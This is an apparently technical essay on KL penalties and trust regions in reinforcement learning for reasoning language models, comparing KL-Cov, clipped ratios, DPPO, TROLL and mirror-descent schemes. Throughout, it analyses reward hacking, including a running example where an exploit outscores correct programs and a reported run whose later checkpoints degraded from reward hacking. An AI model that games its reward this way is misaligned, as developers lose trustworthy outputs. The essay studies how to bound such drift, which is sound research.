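The motivating example compares two uses of the word "Wait" in one reasoning trace. After the first, which came early and had a score of 0.47, the model checked its work and found that it had misread the problem. After the second, at token 1,273 with a score of −4.13, the model reopened a step it had already confirmed, which added about 700 tokens. One trace is weak evidence for treating low confidence as a sign of waste, since a genuine correction can also begin with an unlikely word.

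Like SENT, this rule anchors the tokens that the current policy is confident about. However, its penalty on a token depends on the response's length and correctness, so a given prefix has no fixed $\beta(s)$ and the temperature formula holds only loosely. The downward push should also make the policy more certain, because it applies mainly to low-probability tokens, with no matching push on likely ones. If it applied to all of the policy's own samples, it would cancel out on average, for the same reason that the K1 estimator has no average effect in the loss.

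The table compares five models on four mathematics benchmarks before and after training. The last column covers an alternative by Zeng and colleagues that keeps the KL penalty uniform but changes the token-level advantages. Each entry gives average tokens per response, then accuracy in percent.

| Model | Before training | Selective penalty | Uniform penalty, changed advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
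| Qwen 0.6B | 5,890 / 40.7 | 2,023 / 42.3 | 1,806 / 36.3 |
| DeepScaleR 1.5B | 4,741 / 59.6 | 1,698 / 56.1 | 1,993 / 55.9 |
| Qwen 4B | 6,132 / 62.4 | 1,886 / 61.0 | 2,026 / 62.3 |
| Phi-Reasoning 4B | 5,515 / 59.6 | 2,919 / 62.0 | 2,992 / 62.6 |
| Qwen 8B | 6,252 / 61.9 | 1,476 / 62.7 | 2,313 / 68.3 |

Responses became 47% to 76% shorter with the selective penalty, and accuracy changed by at most 3.5 points in either direction. The accuracy comparison favors the trained models, however, because evaluation cut responses off at 8,192 tokens. The untrained Qwen 8B already averaged 7,737 tokens on AIME, so many of its attempts were probably cut off before they finished. A uniform penalty shortened responses almost as much in most cases, so lifting the KL penalty on some tokens does not seem necessary for making responses shorter.

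### KL-Cov slows the tokens that reduce entropy most

Cui, Zhang and colleagues proposed KL-Cov in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025). Their aim was to stop the policy's entropy from collapsing early in training. Entropy falls when training raises tokens that are already likely or lowers tokens that are already unlikely, and a score for each sampled token measures this:

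$$c_t=\big(\log\pi(o_t)-\overline{\log\pi}\big)\,\big(A_t-\bar A\big),$$

where the bars denote averages over all tokens in the batch. The average of this score is the covariance between log probability and advantage. KL-Cov ranks the tokens by score and adds a KL penalty to those at the top, measured from the rollout policy.

Cao and colleagues, who reimplemented the method, give the original setting for the share of selected tokens as 0.0002, or one in 5,000. At that rate, many responses contain no selected tokens.

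The formula implies that these tokens, the top 0.02% by score, should be almost entirely rare tokens in failed responses. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports an entropy of 0.3657 for its model before training, which puts the average log probability near −0.37. A token that the model is certain of has a log probability of zero, so the first factor can't exceed 0.37. If 4 of 16 responses are correct, such a token in a correct response scores at most about 0.64, while a token with probability 0.01 in a wrong response scores about 2.5. The penalty therefore mostly keeps training from eliminating unusual options because they once appeared in a wrong answer.

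KL-Cov restrains the policy only within a batch. At the first update, the policy and the rollout policy are the same, so an exact KL penalty has no gradient. The batch sizes that Cao and colleagues list imply two updates per batch, so the penalty would act only on the second. When the next batch begins, the rollout policy is a fresh copy of the current policy, and the measured distance returns to zero. The optimum under KL-Cov is therefore not an exponential tilt of the initial model, and the method doesn't bound amplification or total distance from that model. A token that keeps earning negative advantages will still disappear, but more slowly.

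verl's *Recipe*, the method's page in the documentation of the verl training framework, reports that KL-Cov beat GRPO by an average of 2.0 points with a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4 with a 32-billion-parameter one. At the larger size, the gains on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 were 15.0 and 14.6 points.

Other comparisons are less favourable. In the reimplementation by Cao and colleagues at 1.5 billion parameters, KL-Cov averaged 40.6% accuracy, above GRPO's 34.9% but below SENT's 44.0%, with the same doubts about the baseline. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) found that KL-Cov had the best average at 7 billion parameters, with 35.7% over five benchmarks. At 3 billion, the best average came from Clip-Cov, a related method that removes the gradient from a few high-covariance tokens and uses no penalty. The rankings varied with model size and metric.

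In the same comparison, runs that kept more entropy were not consistently more accurate, and GTPO lost nearly all its entropy early yet still scored 71.0% on MATH500 with the 7B model. If entropy is a poor guide to accuracy, choosing tokens by their effect on entropy needs a more direct justification. One test would be to compare this choice with penalising an equally small random set of tokens. For Clip-Cov, *Revisiting Entropy* includes a similar control that drops the gradients of randomly chosen tokens with positive advantages.

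Clip-Cov also failed in a way that matters for choosing the reference. Its 7B run fell from 60.8% on MATH500 at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000 and never recovered. Responses ran to the token limit, and almost none contained a final answer in the required box. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* attributes the lack of recovery to nearly every response failing. When all responses in a group get the same reward, their advantages are zero, so most updates had no reward signal and no tokens for Clip-Cov to act on.

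KL-Cov would have the same weakness. When advantages are zero, the policy doesn't move away from the rollout policy, so a penalty on that distance has no effect. A penalty toward the initial model would still pull the policy back, and with no reward signal opposing it, even a small coefficient could eventually be enough. SENT's penalty would do this only at low-entropy tokens, which would help if the policy's endless repetitions had low entropy.

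## Limiting each update instead of the total distance: trust regions

KL-Cov penalises distance from the rollout policy at only a few tokens. A trust region limits that distance for the whole policy, but only within one batch. Most developers who drop the KL penalty still use GRPO's clip, which is a crude trust region.

### From TRPO to the clipped ratio

Trust regions address a problem that exists even when the reward has no errors. The rollout policy generates the responses in a batch. After several gradient updates, the updated policy would generate different responses, and the batch becomes less and less useful for judging their quality.

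Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), which Schulman and colleagues published in 2015, therefore maximises the improvement estimated from the batch, subject to a limit on the divergence between the new policy and the rollout policy. It rests on a theorem that Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, rework for language models, where a response has up to $T$ tokens and earns one reward at the end:

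$$J(\pi)-J(\pi_{\mathrm{old}})\ \ge\ L(\pi)-2\,\xi\,T(T-1)\,D_{\max}^2.$$

Here $J$ is the average reward, $L$ is the estimated improvement and $\xi$ is the largest possible absolute reward. $D_{\max}$ is the largest total variation distance between the two policies' next-token distributions after any prefix. Total variation is the amount of probability that moves from some tokens to others, so lowering a token's probability from 0.99 to 0.80 gives a distance of at least 0.19.

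For long responses the theorem is of little direct use. $L$ can be at most $2\xi TD_{\max}$, so the right-hand side is positive only if $D_{\max}$ is below $1/(T-1)$, or about 0.0001 for a response of 10,000 tokens. Qi and colleagues use thresholds of 0.15 and 0.2 in their experiments. They also prove a second version that they call tighter for long responses. It subtracts $4\xi\bar D$, where $\bar D$ is the expected sum of the distances along a response. But $L$ never exceeds $2\xi\bar D$, so this version cannot guarantee any improvement and only limits how much worse the policy can get. The case for trust regions in language models therefore has to rest on experiments.

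TRPO enforces its constraint with second-order methods, which require too much computation for large models, as *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) notes. Schulman and colleagues replaced TRPO with PPO in 2017. *BandPO* (2026) describes two versions of PPO, one with a KL penalty and one with a clipped ratio. The clipped version became the standard for language models, and GRPO inherited it.

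### Why the clip does not bound the KL divergence

The clip removes a token's gradient only after its ratio has passed the limit in the direction the advantage favours. At the first update on a new batch, every ratio is 1 and the clip has no effect, so a single big update can carry a ratio far past the limit. The clip doesn't pull the ratio back afterward. Because tokens share weights, updates on other tokens can also keep changing a token's ratio after its own gradient is gone.

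The ratio is a poor measure of distance. The total variation distance at a position is half the average of $|r-1|$ over all the tokens the rollout policy could have sampled there, but the clip uses only the value for the token that was sampled. The table gives a two-token example from Qi and colleagues and adds the KL divergence from the rollout policy, calculated by treating all other tokens as one.

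| Change in probability | Ratio | Total variation | KL divergence (nats) | Clip at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 to 0.01 | 100 | 0.0099 | 0.0095 | Gradient removed |
| 0.99 to 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.18 | No effect |

The clip stops the smaller change and permits one with 19 times the divergence.

Even if clipping kept every token's ratio between 0.8 and 1.2, whether or not the token was sampled, it would only loosely limit updates on long reasoning responses. While training on one batch, the policy could still move about 0.02 nats from the rollout policy at each position, or about 200 nats over 10,000 tokens.

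### DPPO measures the change in probability

Qi and colleagues propose Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO), which keeps the structure of the clip but changes when it applies. DPPO removes a token's gradient if the update would push the token's probability further from its rollout value and the distribution at that position has already moved by more than a threshold. Storing whole distributions over a vocabulary would take too much memory, so the simplest version compares only the sampled token's current and rollout probabilities. A version that tracks the 20 most likely tokens performed about the same.

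*BandPO* takes a similar approach, converting a limit on divergence into a clip range that depends on the token's probability. With a total variation limit of 0.15, for example, a token with probability 0.01 could become 16 times as likely, while one with probability 0.9 could fall only to 0.83 times its original probability. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that DPPO still uses the same threshold at every position in a response.

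To test stability, Qi and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on 1,460 mathematics problems that the initial model could solve at least some of the time. A stable algorithm should reach 100% training accuracy on these problems. Two methods without a trust region collapsed, while DPPO came close to 100%.

They then looked for the smallest restriction that would prevent collapse. It was enough to block updates that had lowered a token's probability by more than 0.5 in a response with a negative advantage. A limit of 0.8 was too loose. Updates beyond the 0.5 limit made up at most 0.5% of the total. This fits reports that a tiny KL coefficient can prevent collapse, and it suggests that stability alone requires hardly any closeness to the initial model.

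The experiments also show that the exact definition of the rollout policy affects training stability. Developers usually generate responses with one program and train with another, and the two compute slightly different probabilities from the same weights. When Qi and colleagues measured distance from the probabilities recomputed by the training program, the mismatch grew and training collapsed. Training stayed stable when they used the generating program's own probabilities instead. This also removes the need for recomputation, which they estimate saves about 25% of the training cost.

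In five larger experiments, with models of 8 and 30 billion parameters, DPPO learned faster than GRPO with clip-higher and reached higher scores. The GRPO baseline collapsed in one of the experiments.

The most relevant result for soft maximisation comes from a run in which Qi and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct against an 8-billion-parameter reward model. They evaluated it on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general instruction following. At step 150, DPPO's length-corrected win rate was 80.9%, compared with 77.1% for GRPO and 59.4% before training. By step 450, DPPO's learned reward had risen from 51 to 70, but later checkpoints did worse on AlpacaEval, which Qi and colleagues attribute to reward hacking. The trust region held throughout but did not prevent this decline, and they limited the damage by using the checkpoint from step 150.

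### TROLL projects each distribution back

Becker, Freymuth and colleagues (2025), in *TROLL*, enforce a KL limit at each token by projection. If the policy's next-token distribution $\tilde\pi$ lies more than $\varepsilon=0.05$ nats from the rollout policy's, the algorithm replaces it in the loss with the closest distribution inside the limit:

$$\pi\ \propto\ \exp\left(\frac{\eta\log\pi_{\mathrm{old}}+\log\tilde\pi}{\eta+1}\right).$$

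This is a weighted average of the two sets of log probabilities. Few tokens break the limit, and the algorithm finds the weight $\eta$ numerically for each one that does. It keeps up to 64 of the most likely tokens at each position, though 5 to 10 usually cover 99.999% of the probability. Unlike the clip, the projection leaves a gradient for tokens at the limit.

The table shows the percentage of 1,024 held-out mathematics problems that each of two models solved after training. The five algorithms differ mainly in how they compute and normalise advantages.

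| Algorithm | Qwen3-8B, clip | Qwen3-8B, TROLL | Qwen2.5-7B, clip | Qwen2.5-7B, TROLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 64.0 | 69.1 | 32.3 | 38.9 |
| Dr. GRPO | 65.3 | 67.4 | 33.1 | 38.9 |
| PPO | 60.2 | 71.5 | 32.4 | 35.3 |
| GSPO | 0.0 | 70.6 | 9.3 | 39.0 |
| REINFORCE++ | 62.6 | 72.8 | 32.3 | 38.0 |

On programming tasks, the gain was 7 to 18 points. TROLL also kept more entropy. The baseline used a clip of 0.2 on both sides, so some of the advantage might disappear against DAPO's wider upper bound. But Becker and colleagues also tested one method that adapts its clip range, and TROLL clearly outperformed it.

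The KL limit applies to the projected distribution in the loss, but the model generates the next batch from its own unprojected distribution. An extra loss term pulls that distribution toward the projection without forcing it inside the limit. Even within the limit, 0.05 nats per token allows 500 nats over a response of 10,000 tokens. Becker and colleagues state that they do not constrain the policy to a fixed reference model.

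### Better trust regions let rare tokens grow faster

Both methods loosen the limit on unlikely tokens, and this seems to be part of why they learn faster. Qi and colleagues found that lifting GRPO's clip for tokens with a probability below 0.1 sped up learning. Many of the tokens that GRPO clips most often are useful, such as numbers and words like "Wait" and "Since".

This has a drawback for soft maximisation. A limit on the ratio limits amplification within a single batch, much as the exponential tilt does, but a limit on total variation or KL divergence does not limit amplification. Suppose a token that begins an exploit has a probability of one in a million, each limit holds exactly, and the policy always moves as far as the limit allows.

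| Limit per batch | Probability after one batch | Batches until it exceeds 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of 1.28 (clip-higher) | 0.00000128 | 54 |
| KL divergence of 0.05 nats (TROLL) | 0.0064 | 6 |
| Total variation of 0.2 (DPPO) | 0.2 | 3 |

Real training is much slower because the learning rate is low and the policy must sample the token before reinforcing it, but the ordering should hold where the limit is what restrains the policy. The difference hardly matters in a run of thousands of batches, since even 54 batches is a short time.

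### Kimi's mirror descent resets the reference at every iteration

Policy mirror descent is a softer kind of trust region that penalises distance from the recent policy instead of forbidding it. *Kimi k1.5* describes training the policy in each iteration to maximise reward minus a KL penalty, with the policy at the start of that iteration as the reference. Xu, Lu and colleagues report that Moonshot AI used this method to train both Kimi K1.5 and K2, so it has worked on a model that Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* says has a trillion parameters.

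If $\tau$ is the weight of that penalty, the optimum of iteration $i$ is

$$\pi_{i+1}(y)=\frac{\pi_i(y)\,e^{R(y)/\tau}}{Z_i}.$$

*Stochastic MeanFlow Policies* (2026) gives the same multiplicative update for policies in general. Taking logarithms gives $R=\tau\log(\pi_{i+1}/\pi_i)+\tau\log Z_i$, so we can train the policy by reducing the squared difference between the two sides. The training can use responses from an older policy, which makes generation easier to organise.

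The term $\tau\log Z_i$ is hard to estimate from a few responses. The average sampled reward is a simple substitute, and it makes the updates smaller. Suppose the policy solves a problem 1% of the time and $\tau=0.1$. The exact optimum would solve it 99.5% of the time. With the average reward, no policy can satisfy the equation for every response, and the best compromise solves the problem about 26% of the time. *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization* finds that this substitution makes updates most conservative when the policy solves only a small fraction of problems.

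Limiting each update does not limit how far the policy moves over the whole run. Penalizing distance from the current policy amounts to resetting the reference at every iteration, so the tilts multiply. After $n$ exact iterations the effective coefficient is $\tau/n$, which goes to zero however large $\tau$ is. In the running programming example, an exploit earns 1.1 and a correct program earns 1. With $\tau=100$, one iteration raises the odds of a correct program against a wrong one by only 1%, but exploits still outnumber correct programs after about 2,900 iterations.

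Each step also adds its own tilt when a hard limit replaces the penalty. *A unified view of entropy-regularized Markov decision processes* (2017) observes that enforcing a divergence as a constraint instead of a penalty amounts to changing the learning rate. A run with a hard limit therefore acts like one in which the penalty's weight varies from step to step.

### How small steps add up

A hard limit also allows an estimate of total drift. Suppose each step moves the policy by at most $\delta$ nats, measured over whole responses. In the Fisher approximation used earlier for the moving average, KL divergence is proportional to the squared length of a small step. If $n$ steps all point the same way, their lengths add up, so the total divergence is at most about $n^2\delta$. If their directions are random, the squared lengths add up instead, so the total is at most about $n\delta$.

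With $\delta=0.0001$ and 1,000 steps, the total is 100 nats in the first case and 0.1 in the second. Training falls in between, because the reward pushes in a steady direction and sampling noise does not. The steady part soon accounts for most of the total. If only a tenth of each step's length points in a constant direction, the total is about 1.1 nats, and 1 nat of that comes from the constant part.

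These figures are only rough at distances like 100 nats, because the Fisher matrix changes as the policy moves. The exploit in the programming example lets us check the approximation at a shorter distance. The exploit's probability could rise from 1% to 100% in about 210 steps of 0.0001 nats each. The approximation puts the total distance at 4.4 nats, and the true value is 4.6. So a per-step limit that looks extremely strict can allow complete reward hacking within a small part of a long run.

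### Penalising both distances keeps the tilt

Soft maximisation survives if the trust region accompanies a penalty toward the initial model. Let $a$ be the weight of the penalty on distance from the initial model $p_0$, and $b$ the weight of the penalty on distance from the current policy $\pi_t$. The next policy maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[R]-a\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p_0)-b\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t).$$

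Setting the derivative to the same constant for every response gives

$$\log\frac{\pi_{t+1}}{p_0}=\frac{1}{a+b}\left(R+b\log\frac{\pi_t}{p_0}\right)+\text{constant}.$$

At a fixed point, $\pi_{t+1}=\pi_t$, so $\log(\pi/p_0)=R/a$ plus a constant. This is the exponential tilt with coefficient $a$. Each step multiplies the remaining gap to the tilt by $b/(a+b)$, so $b$ affects only how fast the policy converges.

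The table applies this to the programming example with $b=50$. It compares a penalty toward the current policy alone with one that adds $a=0.5$.

| Steps | $b$ alone: correct | $b$ alone: exploit | Both: correct | Both: exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.612 | 0.039 | 0.444 | 0.026 |
| 250 | 0.897 | 0.078 | 0.576 | 0.036 |
| 500 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.609 | 0.039 |
| 1,000 | 0.720 | 0.280 | 0.612 | 0.039 |
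| 1,500 | 0.486 | 0.514 | 0.612 | 0.039 |

Using both penalties keeps the exploit rate at or below 3.9% but leaves 35% of programs wrong. The other policy is better for much of the run, and a developer who knew when to stop training would prefer it.

The scheme comes from game theory. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022) call it magnetic mirror descent in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria*, with the fixed policy as the magnet. In two-player games, the method finds a quantal response equilibrium, in which each player favours actions with higher expected payoffs against the other but doesn't always choose the best one. The error shrinks by a constant factor per step, as it does above.

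*NashDreamer* (2026), a method for games with hidden information, replaces the second penalty with a PPO-style clip. If a clip can serve as that penalty, ordinary GRPO with a frozen reference model is already a rough form of the scheme for language models. The clip corresponds to $b$ and the KL coefficient $\beta$ corresponds to $a$, although K3's gradient changes the fixed point. Dropping the KL penalty removes the only term that ties the end point to the initial model.

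The choice of magnet matters as much as its weight. *NashDreamer* uses a uniform magnet, which turns the first penalty into an entropy bonus. For a language model, the resulting fixed point would ignore the initial model and make gibberish as likely as any well-written response with the same reward. *NashDreamer* also notes that no convergence results are known for magnetic mirror descent when the magnet changes or its weight falls over time. These changes are the game-playing counterparts of resetting the reference and lowering the KL coefficient. For a single policy with a fixed reward, however, earlier sections derived the ideal end points.

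Adding a trust region still leaves the problem of choosing the coefficient $a$. At $a=0.001$ the tilt permits almost any amplification, and with $b=50$ the policy would need about 35,000 steps to get halfway to it, more than three times the length of DeepSeek's R1-Zero run. The two-penalty scheme is useful only if $a$ is large enough to limit amplification, and most developers of reasoning models have avoided values that large.

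### On-policy training may stay close by itself

The best defense of using trust regions alone is that a penalty for moving away from the initial model may be redundant. In reinforcement learning, the policy learns from its own responses, so it can only reinforce what it already writes. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue in *RL's Razor* that this keeps the policy close to the initial model without any KL term.

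In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, either with GRPO or with supervised fine-tuning on worked answers. GRPO used a reward of 0 or 1 and no KL penalty. They tested each model on six unrelated benchmarks, such as MMLU and HumanEval. With GRPO, accuracy on the new task rose while the benchmark scores hardly changed. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar accuracy on the new task but lowered the benchmark scores much more.

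The difference followed the KL divergence between the initial and trained models, measured on the new task. Shenfeld and colleagues studied this more closely with a small image classifier that had to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even digit counted as correct for an image of an even digit, so many different policies were perfect. The forward KL explained 96% of the variance in forgetting, compared with 93% for the reverse KL and at most 58% for measures of weight change. With language models, the forward KL explained 71%. When they fine-tuned the classifier on the correct labels closest to its initial outputs, it forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning.

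They also tested whether the cause was reinforcement learning's use of wrong answers, as a concurrent study by Lai and colleagues had proposed. A method that learned only from the policy's own correct responses behaved like GRPO, while one that learned from other models' right and wrong responses behaved like supervised fine-tuning. The policy therefore seems to stay close because it learns from its own responses.

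Shenfeld and colleagues support this with a theorem. With a 0/1 reward and under regularity conditions, policy gradient training converges to the policy closest to the initial model among those that always pass. If the policy can represent any distribution, that policy is the limit of the exponential tilt as $\beta$ approaches zero. If the theorem described real runs, training without a penalty would preserve the odds between passing responses, and adding a tiny coefficient would change little.

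In the simplest case, ordinary gradient steps do not seem to lead to the closest passing policy. The proof treats training as a series of exact projections, in which the policy fully matches its own passing responses before the next round. With independent scores, gradient steps instead follow the growth condition of Moya and colleagues, which favours the more common kind of passing response. Suppose the initial model passes 20% of the time, and exploits make up 5% of its passing responses. By the time gradient steps have raised the pass rate to 99%, the exploits' share has fallen to about 0.3%. If their share starts at 60%, it rises to about 89%. The closest passing policy would keep the share at its starting value in both cases.

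Their digit-replacement experiment is a harder test because it used a real language model. The closest passing policy would have been correct about half the time, but after GRPO only 2.2% of responses were correct. On-policy training therefore ended far from the closest solution in correctness, which matters most.

The theorem also doesn't cover graded or learned rewards. In the programming example, the only policy with the highest reward always writes the exploit, so the closest highest-reward policy does too. In the run by Ramé and colleagues without a KL penalty, on-policy training did not keep Gemma 7B close to its initial model.

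Shenfeld and colleagues show that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. They did not compare it with reinforcement learning under a KL penalty, and they acknowledge that the behaviour of much larger models is unknown. They also did not study online methods that train on slightly outdated responses, which most large runs now use.

Their preferred measure, the forward KL divergence from the initial model, would also be poor at detecting reward hacking. If an exploit rises from one in a million to 10% of responses, the forward KL is only about 0.11 nats, because the policy is still almost as likely to write the responses that the initial model wrote. The reverse KL is about 1.06 nats. A developer who uses only a trust region, and relies on on-policy training to limit the total distance from the initial model, should at least log the reverse KL from that model.
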